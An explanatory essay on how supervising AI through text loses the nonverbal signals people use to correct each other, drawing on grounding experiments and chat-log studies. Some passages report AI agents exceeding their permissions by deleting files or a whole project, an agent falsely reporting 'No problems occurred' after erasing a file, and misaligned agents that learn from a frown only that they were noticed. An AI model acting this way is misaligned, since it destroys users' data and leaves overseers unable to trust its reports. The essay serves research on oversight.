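# Nonverbal correction signals and the supervision of AI through text

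## Which signals besides words does a text channel remove?

People who work side by side often correct one another with nonverbal signals, such as a frown, a pause before "yes" or a glance at the wrong item. Most supervision of artificial intelligence happens through text, with a supervisor typing a request, scoring an answer or reading a report. "Supervisor" here means anyone who instructs, rates, reviews or can stop an AI system. Psychologists, roboticists and machine learning researchers have each studied part of what text leaves out, and whether the omission makes AI systems harder to correct.

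Suppose a supervisor types "clean up the old files" to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to run commands and edit files. The folder holds drafts, duplicate exports and a budget spreadsheet that nobody has opened for eleven months but that the auditors want next week. The agent replies with a numbered plan, and the sixth item is to delete every file unopened for six months.

A colleague reading the same plan aloud across the desk could see and hear the supervisor's unease. At item six, the supervisor stops nodding, looks over at the screen and says "ye-es" slowly. The colleague stops and asks whether anything in there is still in use. The supervisor may not have known what was wrong until that question brought the budget to mind. The agent receives only what the supervisor types, so if the supervisor types "ok" after nine seconds of vague unease, the agent sees no sign of that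 unease.

Agents have deleted files that people wanted to keep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Another had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it removed all the project's code. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it expanded the scope of the task. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection is more useful for learning how these failures happen than for estimating how often they do.

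### Grounding, signals and symptoms

A nonverbal signal, in the broad sense, is anything a person conveys besides words, such as facial expression, gaze, gesture, tone or a pause. Prosody is the vocal kind and consists of the pitch, loudness, speed, stress and pauses of speech. It made the supervisor's "yes" sound doubtful. A backchannel is a brief response, such as a nod or "mhm", that a listener gives while the other person keeps talking.

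Psychologists explain the use of these signals through grounding, which is how two partners establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides every contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the partner then accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. Until then, the partner may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, or heard it without understanding it. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". Her query starts a repair, a move that fixes a misunderstanding, such as "I meant the other file".

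Clark and Brennan argued that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding rather than simply waiting for queries like hers. This evidence includes acknowledgments such as "uh huh" and nods, a next turn that fits, and continued attention. Attention is the most basic of these and needs no words. When a listener looks puzzled or turns away, the speaker has reason to think the listener isn't following, and will ordinarily do something about it. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, proposed that speakers even alter an utterance halfway through in response to what they observe. People want more evidence when the stakes are higher, so deleting files calls for more of it than sorting them.

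Written substitutes for nonverbal signs of understanding can mislead. When an agent restates its instructions, that is good evidence that it received them but only weak evidence of how it will act on them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, describes a user who tells a coding agent to patch exactly two errors and touch no other files. The user has the agent restate the rules, takes the restatement as proof of understanding and lets it run. The study classifies the case as an instruction violation.

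(AI researchers also use "grounding" for the link between language and its physical or social setting, a double meaning that *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) sets out. Here the word refers only to the exchange of evidence between partners.)

Some nonverbal behavior is meant for the partner, and some reveals information unintentionally. In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, Clark and Fox Tree (2002) distinguished signals from symptoms, defining a signal as "an action by which one person means something for another". They argued from recorded speech that speakers choose between "uh" and "um", using "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" a longer one. Some earlier researchers had treated both sounds as involuntary by-products of trouble in speaking. Clark and Fox Tree also counted certain nods, smiles and grimaces as signals. The whirring of a hard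 drive, an example from Brennan's (1998) *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, is a symptom. It lets a user know that the machine is working, though nobody built the noise in as a message.

An observer can learn from both deliberate signals and unintended cues, but only deliberate signals need an audience. Someone who grimaces to tell a colleague something has less reason to grimace at a text box, but may still hesitate over the mouse when nobody is watching.

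Designers of AI systems make a related distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a reaction that a person gives on purpose as an evaluation, such as a rating or a typed correction. Implicit feedback is information about a person's judgment that comes from behavior not meant as an evaluation, such as gaze or mouse movement. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) mentions ratings and dwell time, the time someone spends on an item, as the signals that music and film recommenders use. A frown can be either kind of feedback. It is explicit when someone deliberately frowns at a colleague's proposal, but implicit when a webcam records a supervisor frowning while reading alone, and a program then has to infer what the frown was about.

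### What each medium allows

Clark and Brennan listed eight properties of media, which they called constraints, that determine how partners can ground what they say. They used these to classify seven media of the time, from conversation to letters. The face-to-face and telephone columns below follow their classification. The other two columns apply their definitions to current tools, which most closely resemble keyboard conferencing and email among the media they classified.

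| Constraint | What it means | Face to face | Telephone | Typed chat with an AI | Agent working alone, reporting in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Partners share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No | No, though both may have access to the same files |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility | They speak, and hear timing and intonation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
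| Cotemporality | One receives at about the moment the other produces | Yes | Yes | Roughly, once the writer presses send | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No, apart from a stop button | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns follow one another with nothing in between | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, many actions can fall between two messages |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back to the message | No | No | Yes | Yes |
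| Revisability | The sender can change the message before the partner sees it | No | No | Yes | Yes for the report, but the actions have already happened |

The table lists what a medium permits, but we can learn how much each row matters only through experiments. Some gaps are also easier to fill than others. For example, two people on the telephone can regain part of copresence with a shared workspace, which lets both of them see the work in progress.

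Besides sight and sound, a text channel removes simultaneity, which may matter as much. In speech, a listener can say "okay" at the exact point it refers to. Clark and Brennan noted that typists cannot time an acknowledgment so precisely, and that trying to may interrupt the other person. The supervisor's slow "ye-es" was clearly about item six because it came at item six, whereas a typed "hmm, not sure" under a plan of twenty items could apply to any of them. Each acknowledgment also takes more effort in writing, so people tend to confirm their understanding of more material at a time. Brennan observed that they do this in larger installments in email and letters than in talk. A long plan that gets a single verdict is similarly a large installment.

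Pauses also lose their meaning in text. In conversation, even a brief gap before an answer suggests trouble, but according to Clark and Brennan, delays that would cripple a conversation go unnoticed in email. If someone takes nine seconds to type "ok", they might have had doubts or just been drinking coffee.

Text also has advantages over face-to-face talk. *A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog* (2026) rates grounding, the work of establishing shared understanding, as requiring the least effort face to face and significantly more in text between people and computers. Clark and Brennan's own account is more balanced. Typing takes more effort than speaking, and repairs that depend on the other person become very difficult when messages don't arrive in real time. But letter writers can pause without disrupting the exchange, and complicated instructions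 may be easier to read than to hear. A supervisor with a written plan can return to item six an hour later, search for the word "budget", or forward the plan to someone in accounts. The supervisor can also rework a correction until it names exactly the files to keep, and a written correction, unlike a frown, can be reread.

Text still contains some reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI report, describes using reasoning models to find previously unknown misbehavior from the way users respond in their conversations.

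### Two directions of loss

A text channel removes nonverbal signals in both directions between user and agent. Bansal and colleagues sort most of their twelve problems in human-agent communication by direction. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, the user's preferences, and what to do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user, such as what it is about to do and what side effects it has caused.

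Text keeps the supervisor's nonverbal reactions from reaching the AI. Brennan complained in 1998 that systems typically gave users no way to signal "huh?" or "no, I meant". Any current chat model accepts both, but the supervisor has to type them, which requires noticing the trouble and judging it worth a message. A colleague across the desk could act on a visible reaction even if the supervisor had not yet noticed the trouble or decided to mention it.

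A supervisor might also look for signs of doubt in the AI. Brennan cites experiments in which listeners accurately judged how committed a speaker was to an answer from the pauses and fillers before it. An agent can write a guess in the same even prose as a certainty. Giving it a voice or a face would not by itself restore the cue. A drive's whirr is informative because the moving parts make the noise, whereas a synthetic "um" tracks the system's uncertainty only if training or design has linked the two.

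Supervisors often lack information more basic than a sign of doubt, such as what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts show the command an agent wants to run but not its effect on the files. The agent may be no better informed after running it. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Brennan describes an older example, in which a user copies two files into a directory called "public", having forgotten to create it. The computer writes both to a single file of that name, the second over the first, and returns an ordinary prompt. A camera pointed at this user would record a calm face, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Adding the supervisor's nonverbal reactions to the channel is of little use when the supervisor can't see that there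 is a problem.

How much drops out also depends on the setting, and people supervise by text in three main ones.

- **Rating outputs for training.** Raters compare answers, and developers use the verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts the outputs people prefer and in turn helps train another model. A rater who wavers for a minute and then picks answer A contributes the same "A" as one who picks it at once. The AI in training cannot ask the rater what the trouble was.
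- **Chatting.** The supervisor can make a repair in the next message. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes chat, in written or spoken turns, as the predominant form of human-AI communication, and notes a gap between people and AI models in how often they seek clarification.
- **Reviewing an agent's work.** The supervisor approves plans or single commands and reads the result. A session can run to hundreds of steps, according to Zhong and colleagues, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of their 290 reports. With nobody reading the prompts, there is no reaction for any channel to carry.

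### Misunderstanding and misaligned behavior

An AI agent that deletes the budget may have misunderstood what its supervisor wants, or its behavior may be misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its supervisors want because of what it has learned to pursue.

The distinction is well established in AI safety research, though the wording varies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. By that definition, an agent that sincerely mistakes the budget for rubbish is aligned but wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, where it does not realize that harm will follow. "Knowingly" here is very broad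 and includes a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, uses "misalignment" more loosely, to cover any gap between developer and agent. Its narrower labels help with borderline cases. One applies when an agent follows a trained default despite the developer's stated preference, which the labelling guide separates from forgetting or misunderstanding. By the definitions above, this is misaligned behavior, though usually mild. Another label covers failures to follow a clear instruction when nothing in the conversation explains why. The guide discourages speculation about the agent's internal state in these cases, which is sensible because the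 same transcript can fit either diagnosis. Some accidents fit neither. For example, one agent in the collection by Zhong and colleagues tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, which "~" stands for on a command line.

Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to deal with most mistakes. For misalignment, they want better oversight during training, along with monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the model is still misaligned.

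An agent that has misunderstood its supervisor can learn from a frown what the supervisor wants. If the agent took "old" to mean "not opened lately", a frown at item six could prompt it to ask a question, and the budget would not be deleted. Suppose instead that training has rewarded the agent for freeing disk space, and that it has already read a note in the folder about the audit. If it proposes the same plan and gets the same frown, it learns nothing new about the budget, but it does learn that the supervisor has noticed item six.

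## What do people lose when they cannot see or hear each other?

A frown at item six helps only if the person presenting the plan sees it and adjusts. Psychologists have tested how much speakers depend on such reactions by taking the reactions away. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) reports two experiments with 63 pairs of strangers, in which one person told the other about a close call, such as a near miss while skiing. The listener knew nothing about the story beforehand and had no role in telling it.

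The researchers sorted the listeners' responses into generic ones, such as a nod or "mhm", which would suit almost any story, and specific ones, which fit only what the narrator has just said. For example, one listener looked frightened when the narrator said that a stranger had ordered her into his car. Specific responses can also be verbal. When another narrator described foolishly climbing a cliff instead of taking an easier way out, the listener supplied the phrase "going up the road", and the narrator adopted it.

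In the first experiment, some listeners only had to listen, or to prepare to summarize or retell the story, while others had to count the days until Christmas as the narrator talked. In the first minute, the counting listeners gave fewer than half as many generic responses as the rest (6.1 against 13.3) and almost no specific ones (0.3 against 3.8). Raters who could not see the listeners then scored how well each story was told. Stories told to counting listeners averaged 2.15 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the others. Other raters, who read only plot summaries, found no difference in the stories' potential, so duller plots did not explain the lower scores.

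But those narrators knew about the counting and may not have bothered to try. In the second experiment, narrators were told only that the listener would be listening for something. Half the listeners secretly pressed a button at every word that began with "t". They watched the narrator constantly and listened closely, but not to the meaning. They still gave generic responses at about 80% of the normal rate, but specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08. The researchers also counted up to three faults in how each story ended, such as rambling or stopping abruptly. Stories told to the "t" counters averaged 2.25 faults, compared with 0.40 for the others.

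One of the affected narrators was a skilled storyteller who had worked as a logger. He described running from a falling tree until its end clipped his foot like a whip. His listener gave a slight nod and a smile. The narrator then began to speak haltingly, explained again that there had been no escape route, and said "I don't know how exciting that is".

Distracting the listener clearly made the storytelling worse. Bavelas and colleagues could not prove that the missing winces and gasps were the reason, because influence runs both ways and a flat story also draws fewer reactions. But steady nodding was evidently not enough to keep the narrators telling their stories well. Like a nod, a typed "ok" under a plan of twenty items is a generic response. It would suit any plan, and a supervisor can type it without having taken in every item.

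### A correction in four seconds

A story has no correct ending, so that research cannot show whether reactions prevent mistakes. Clark and Krych used a task with a right answer. One student, the director, had a finished Lego model behind a screen and told another student, the builder, how to copy it from loose blocks. Each pair made ten models of six to eight blocks. None of the models looked like a familiar object, so the director could not just name what to build.

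In one recorded exchange, a director called Susan is telling her builder, Tess, where the next block goes. Susan has said "but only covers the" when Tess holds the block just above the place she thinks Susan means. Susan finishes her phrase with "last two", sees that Tess has the wrong place and adds "not those two". About half a second later, Tess moves the block to a second place. Susan says "not that two", and Tess tries a third. Susan has only said "but" when Tess moves again, and Susan says "yes those two". Tess has tried four places in about four seconds without speaking.

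Tess was wrong three times, but this caused almost no trouble because she showed what she was about to do. Susan could correct her while a block was still hovering over the model, so nobody had to take the model apart. What Susan said also depended on what Tess did, since she could not have planned to say "not those two" before Tess picked the wrong two.

Clark and Krych analyzed 332 actions by builders in sixteen video clips and found that two thirds were gestures that served only to communicate. Holding a block over its intended place accounted for about 40% of all the actions, while pointing with a finger was rare. In 29 cases the builder visibly hesitated, for example by keeping a block high above the model, and every time the director gave more information, as if the builder had asked a question. Directors broke off their own sentences at least 44 times to respond to something the builder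 was doing, and usually never finished them.

The director's timing also mattered. A "yes" had to come within roughly a second of the builder's gesture, or the builder would take the silence as a "no". When a director called Jane had not confirmed a block after 1.4 seconds, her builder looked up at her, and she shook her head. In another pair, a builder held a block over one spot and then moved it towards another. The director said "yeah that end" a tenth of a second before the block got there. The builder went back to the first spot, apparently because he inferred from the timing that the "yeah" was for that one.

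### Hiding the work, the face and the reply

To measure how much each source of information helped, Clark and Krych put barriers on the table. For half of the 28 pairs who worked together, a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. For five of each pair's ten models, a high barrier hid their faces from each other. Another ten pairs did not interact. Their directors recorded instructions, and the builders worked from the tape later, pausing and rewinding freely.

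| Condition | Average building time per model | Models with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, with the builder's work visible | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Talking, with the builder's work hidden | 194 seconds | 5% |
| Working from a recording | 245 seconds | 39% |

Hiding the work doubled the building time but hardly affected accuracy. The pairs made up for the missing view by talking more, using 450 words per model instead of 213. On the model that the researchers timed in detail, checking took up 21% of the time when the work was hidden and 5% when it was visible. A builder behind a barrier has to describe the result and wait for a "yeah" because the director cannot see whether the block is in the right place.

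Hiding the faces had no significant effect on any measure. Pairs who could see each other's faces were eight seconds faster on average, but that could easily be chance. The builders had little time to look at faces anyway, since they spent 83% of the time looking at their own blocks. When they glanced up, it was often to see why the director was having trouble.

Removing the chance to reply did the most harm, and extra time did not make up for it. Directors spent an average of 274 seconds recording the instructions for each model, and builders paused or rewound the tape nearly eight times per model. Builders still got 12.5% of blocks wrong, against 0.8% when pairs could talk with the work hidden. The best recorded pair did only as well as the worst talking pair. Most of the errors seem to have come from the instructions. The builder with the worst recording got all ten models wrong, and another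 person given the same recording got nine wrong. The director had heard no questions and seen no misplaced blocks, so had no way to find out which instructions were inadequate.

In this task, pairs were more accurate when the builder could respond and faster when the director could see the work, but seeing each other's faces improved neither accuracy nor speed. Someone who writes one long prompt and leaves an agent to work alone is somewhat like the directors who made recordings, although an agent can stop to ask a question, which a builder working from a tape could not do. Chatting with an AI is closer to talking with a builder whose work is hidden, except that typing is slower than speech.

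Two features of the task limit the comparison with supervising AI. The director had a finished model to check against, so they always knew what a correct block looked like. The supervisor who felt uneasy about the old files had no such reference. The builders also wanted to build what the directors described, so the experiment provides evidence about misunderstanding but little about misaligned behavior.

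### A late or rotated view

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, examined the effect of seeing only the work. Participants sat in separate rooms and talked over a good audio link. A "helper" who could see the solution to a four-piece puzzle described it to a "worker", who assembled the pieces on a computer screen. The researchers controlled whether the helper could see the worker's screen and, if so, with how much delay.

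In the first experiment, twelve pairs took an average of 75 seconds per puzzle when the helper could not see the work and 51 seconds when the helper could see it without delay. With a three-second delay they took 69 seconds, which was not significantly faster than with no view. The same researchers had found earlier that communication began to break down when the delay exceeded about one second. This fits the exchange between Susan and Tess, in which a three-second delay would have covered most of the conversation.

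The view of the work helped most when the pieces were hard to describe. Some pairs worked with plain colors, such as red and yellow, and others with tartan patterns that had no obvious names. The tartan puzzles took much longer than the plain ones without a view of the work, but the difference almost disappeared with an immediate view. Many corrections in real work are about things that are hard to put into words, such as the tone of a letter or the layout of a page, so a view of the work may matter more for these than for simple requests.

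Gergle and colleagues argue that a shared view helps in two ways. The helper can see how far the task has got, and so when to give the next instruction, and can also see whether the worker has understood the last one. Words can convey both, but less clearly. In one exchange without a shared view, a worker said "I got it", which could have meant that he understood the description or that he had picked up the piece. The helper went on describing the piece until the worker said it again.

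A second experiment, with 32 pairs, comes closer to supervision through progress reports. Puzzles took 50 seconds when the helper saw the work continuously and 73 when the worker had to press a button to send a snapshot. The researchers also rotated the helper's picture on some trials, so that "left" for one person might be "up" for the other. This increased the average time from 37 seconds to 86. Workers who relied on snapshots sent more than twice as many when the picture was rotated, but the extra snapshots did not make up for the lack of a common way to describe what they showed. A supervisor and an agent could have a similar problem if one thinks of a folder as "the audit papers" and the other works from a list of file names and dates.

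These results support Clark and Krych's finding about the view of the work more strongly than their finding about faces. Gergle and colleagues did not test faces, though they cite reviews in which many earlier studies failed to confirm the once common belief that people need to see each other's faces to coordinate well.

### Reading thoughts and feelings

Placing blocks involves little emotion, and a supervisor's unease about a plan might be easier to see than a builder's idea of where a block goes. *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) tested how well people can tell what someone else is thinking and feeling, and which information they need to do it.

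The researchers first filmed students in pairs, each trying to persuade the other about the most influential films of the past ten years. Afterwards the students watched their own recordings, stopped the tape wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. Their notes included "Why am I doing this?" and "beaten". The researchers chose sixteen of these moments and gave 197 other students the preceding half minute or so as full video, sound only, a written transcript or silent video. These students tried to infer what the person had thought or felt, and the researchers gave each guess up to two points for matching what the person had reported.

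The table shows the results for those who had the standard instruction, which was to infer both thoughts and feelings.

| What the observers had | Thoughts (out of 16) | Feelings (out of 16) | Total (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video with sound | 4.06 | 5.00 | 9.06 |
| Sound only | 4.90 | 3.96 | 8.86 |
| Transcript | 2.74 | 3.38 | 6.12 |
| Silent video | 1.86 | 2.29 | 4.15 |

All four groups did better than chance, but even observers with the full video earned less than a third of the available points. Observers who heard the voice scored 2.7 points higher than those who only read the words. Adding the picture to the sound gained only another 0.2 points, which was not a significant difference. Most of the useful information that observers lost here by having only text was therefore in the voice.

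Hall and Schmid Mast suggest several reasons why the picture added so little. Observers may go to the words first and look for other clues only when the words don't help. Anyone listening to the words also hears the tone, with no extra effort. Faces in ordinary conversation are also ambiguous. Studies in which people read faces accurately have mostly used posed or specially selected expressions of basic emotions, whereas someone losing an argument about films may show it in an unusual way or not at all.

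The scoring may have favored words. The correct answers were descriptions written by people who had just listened to themselves talking, which may have influenced how they remembered feeling. The observers also had to answer in words. Each group in the table had only 13 to 24 people, all judging the same sixteen moments. They watched recordings rather than taking part in the conversation. The instructions also mattered. Observers who saw the silent video and were asked only about feelings scored 5.38, though the improvement over 4.15 was not statistically significant.

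Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, avoided the problem of written answers by having people rate feelings with a slider. They filmed people talking about emotional events in their lives, then had the speakers rate from moment to moment how positive or negative they had felt. Observers watched or listened to the recordings and rated the speaker's feelings in the same way. Accuracy was the correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. It averaged 0.47 for observers who could see and hear the speaker, 0.31 for those who could only hear and 0.21 for those who could only see.

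Sound was again more useful than the picture, but this time the picture added a good deal to the sound. The two results are compatible if the face reveals more about whether someone feels good or bad than about what they are thinking. The comparison is weaker because the data for people who could both see and hear came from an earlier study by the same group. Zaki and colleagues also had no transcript condition, so they could not separate the speaker's tone from the words.

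Zaki and colleagues also found that speakers showed more intense emotion in their faces and posture when they talked about good experiences than about bad ones. Only people who described themselves as emotionally expressive tended to show negative feelings strongly. The researchers attribute this to social rules that encourage people to look pleasant, which also make a smile a poor guide to how someone feels. A correction usually begins with a negative reaction, which many people tone down in company, so even a colleague across the desk might miss the unease of a polite or reserved supervisor.

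### Tone in writing

Writers often don't realize that their tone has been lost. In five experiments reported in *Egocentrism over E-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) found that people overestimated how well they could communicate by email, including whether a reader would recognize sarcasm. Two of the experiments suggested that this happens because someone who means a sentence sarcastically hears it that way while typing, and has difficulty imagining how it reads to someone who doesn't hear the sarcasm.

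This overconfidence matters because a writer who knew the tone was missing could add a few words to replace it. A supervisor who types "sure, delete everything" in exasperation may think the objection is obvious, but the written words give permission. If the supervisor had said them aloud, the tone would have given the listener a reason to check.

### Typing a reply instead of speaking it

In most of these experiments people could at least speak. *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback* (Fox Tree and Clark, 2013) compared spoken replies with typed ones. A director described twelve abstract shapes over a video link, and one, two or three "matchers" tried to put cards in the same order within five minutes. The director always spoke, while the matchers could speak in some groups and only type in others. Everyone could see each other's faces in both conditions.

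With a single matcher, pairs placed an average of 9.2 of the twelve cards correctly when the matcher could speak and 4.0 when the matcher had to type. Seeing each other's faces did not make up for having to type, which agrees with Clark and Krych's result. However, typing occupied the matchers' hands, so they had less opportunity to gesture. The time limit must also have lowered the typing pairs' scores, and they might have caught up with more time.

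The transcripts help to explain the difference. Matchers who typed and matchers who spoke both asked for more information 1.8 times per session, but those who typed contributed their own ideas less often. Matchers who spoke added a detail to the director's description 5.2 times per session, for example by asking whether one leg was thicker than the other, while those who typed did so 1.8 times. Matchers who spoke also proposed a different way of seeing a shape 2.8 times per session, for example by asking whether the waving man looked like a watering can. In one-to-one sessions, matchers who typed never did this.

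If people supervise AI in the same way, they may still type "what does item six do?" but be less likely to offer "I'd sort these by project, not by date". The second message is more useful to an agent that has misunderstood, because it replaces the wrong interpretation rather than just asking about it. The experiment gives some support for this, since groups whose matchers contributed a larger share of the words tended to get more cards right, although this correlation cannot show that the extra words were the cause.

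The advantage of speech did not appear in larger groups. With two matchers, average scores were 5.2 for speech and 4.6 for typing, and with three they were 5.5 and 5.8. Fox Tree and Clark suggest that text has benefits that grow with group size, since several people can type at once and everyone can look back at the record. The scores suggest that speech also became less effective, because most of the gap closed through spoken groups doing much worse than spoken pairs, while typed groups did only slightly better than typed pairs. Each combination of group size and medium had just four to six groups, too few to show that speech and typing were equally good. The result for pairs is the clearest, and it is the relevant one for a single supervisor working with a single AI.

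### How far people adapt to text

Some researchers think that experiments of this kind exaggerate the loss, because participants have not yet adjusted to the medium. The communication researcher Joseph Walther has argued since the early 1990s that people who cannot see each other learn to put into words what they would otherwise show, and can form similar relationships if they have enough time. In *Let Me Count the Ways* (2005), Walther, Loh and Granka had pairs talk in person or by text chat, and asked one member of each pair to act either friendlier or less friendly. The difference came across as well in text as in person. People also use emoji, punctuation and spellings such as "hmmm" to suggest a tone of voice in text.

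Other evidence also suggests that people adapt. Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists are usually understood even though they get no immediate reactions from readers, apparently because they have learned to write and revise to prevent misunderstanding. Fox Tree and Clark cite research in which people coped better with a medium's limits as they got used to it. They also note that asking for help can be less embarrassing in a text message than face to face. A supervisor who has worked with the same agent for months may have learned which instructions it misreads, and may write "archive means move, never delete" without being asked.

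Adapting slows people down, however. When Clark and Krych hid the work, pairs kept their accuracy by using twice as many words and taking twice as long. Groups that communicate by text also seem to make worse decisions. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making* (Baltes, Dickson and colleagues, 2002), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that groups communicating by computer on average made less effective decisions, took longer and were less satisfied than groups that met in person. Those experiments were done before most people texted regularly, and the difference may be smaller now.

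People adapt to text best when conveying reactions they know they are having. A friendly writer can choose friendlier words, and an annoyed one can add an emoji. But the supervisor who waited nine seconds before typing "ok" had nothing definite to put into words.

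## How do people correct language models in text, and do the models respond?

A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can usually click a thumbs-down button or type an objection. Few people click the button. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%, citing a May 2024 guide on the blog of Nebuly, a software company.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logged conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant with rating buttons under each answer. The developers rated 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. The 2% figure falls within the blog's range, but it counts conversations rather than users. The ratings, spread over about 120 conversations, could have come from a handful of the developers or from as many as a third of them.

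The developers revealed more in their next message. A language model classified about 7% of their turns as negative and 1% as positive, and its labels matched human judgment in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) similarly found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explained that satisfied users often just leave. When a conversation stops, then, the user may be satisfied or may have given up.

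### Repairs in chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for grounding in three collections of English conversations. The first, WildChat, contains chats that people let researchers record in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The second comes from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service, which also used OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant.

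The researchers distinguished several grounding acts. Some address a misunderstanding. Besides repairs, these include reformulations, which reword the request, and restarts, which abandon the conversation and begin again with the same instruction. Others deal with uncertainty, through either a clarification or an "overresponse", which answers more than the partner asked. The rest move the conversation forward, for example by acknowledging a message or asking a follow-up question.

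OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled the messages. To check its labels, three of the researchers labeled ten conversations from each collection. They agreed with one another fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the model scored 0.75 out of 1 against their labels.

| Act | With a language model | With a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% of user turns | 3% |
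| User reformulates the request | 5% of user turns | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% of user turns | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% of assistant turns | 2% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% of assistant turns | 5% |

Users repaired misunderstandings six times as often with a chatbot as with a person, and clarified three times as often as the chatbots did. The lack of nonverbal signals cannot explain the difference in repairs, because people in MultiWOZ also typed, without seeing or hearing their partners, and still made few repairs. The human assistants also clarified no more often than the models. Much of the difference may come from the tasks, since MultiWOZ users had set goals such as finding a hotel, while chatbot users could ask for anything. Shaikh and colleagues caution that such task differences make direct comparisons difficult.

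Some users gave up on a conversation and started another. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or reformulating an instruction from the previous half hour. Counting repairs only within single conversations misses these repairs.

Corrections also came in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 if the user's previous message had done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. One failed exchange may make the next more likely to fail, but the runs could also arise because some requests are harder and some users fussier. Signs of a smooth conversation came in runs too, as one would expect if conversations simply differ in difficulty. In Bing Chat, the chance of such a sign rose from 0.23 to 0.44.

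Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether models would ask questions before a misunderstanding arose. They trained a small model to predict from a user's message alone how the user would react to the answer, and used it to select 1,740 real prompts, some that called for a clarifying or follow-up question and others that called for a plain answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled 96% of the plain-answer prompts correctly but asked the appropriate question in only about 2% of the other cases. The predictor was only modestly better than chance, so some of the prompts selected as needing a question may not have needed one.

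All these logs come from older models. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) replaced the answers in WildChat conversations with new ones from three current leading models and found substantially fewer failures. People would therefore probably need to make fewer repairs today, but the study could not measure a new repair rate because nobody replied to the new answers.

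### Whether the next answer is better

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared answers that drew a complaint with the answers that followed. A reward model, given both the original request and the complaint, scored the later answer higher 74% of the time in WildChat and 58% of the time in LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. Chance would give 50%, so the LMSYS answers, most of which came from a weaker model, hardly improved after users complained.

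Users seldom confirmed that a correction had worked. In the WildChat conversations that Wang and colleagues used, dissatisfied users outnumbered satisfied ones by 10,632 to 4,478. The researchers found only 491 cases of a dissatisfied user becoming satisfied after a revised answer. The true number must be higher, since so few satisfied users reply.

A model can also accept corrections too readily. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested five language models by challenging their answers in three ways, including some answers that needed no correction. Some models resisted almost every correction, even valid ones, while others accepted wrong ones. A supervisor who types "are you sure?" to a compliant model may get a different answer whether or not the first was wrong, so the new answer is weak evidence that the model has understood the objection.

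### Training on typed corrections

Developers would like to train models on these corrections, which users supply without being asked. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They defined feedback broadly, counting a request to label a chart's axis as a sign that the first answer fell short.

Praise was scarcer and could mislead. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), and users praised the model to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some answers to jailbreaking attempts.

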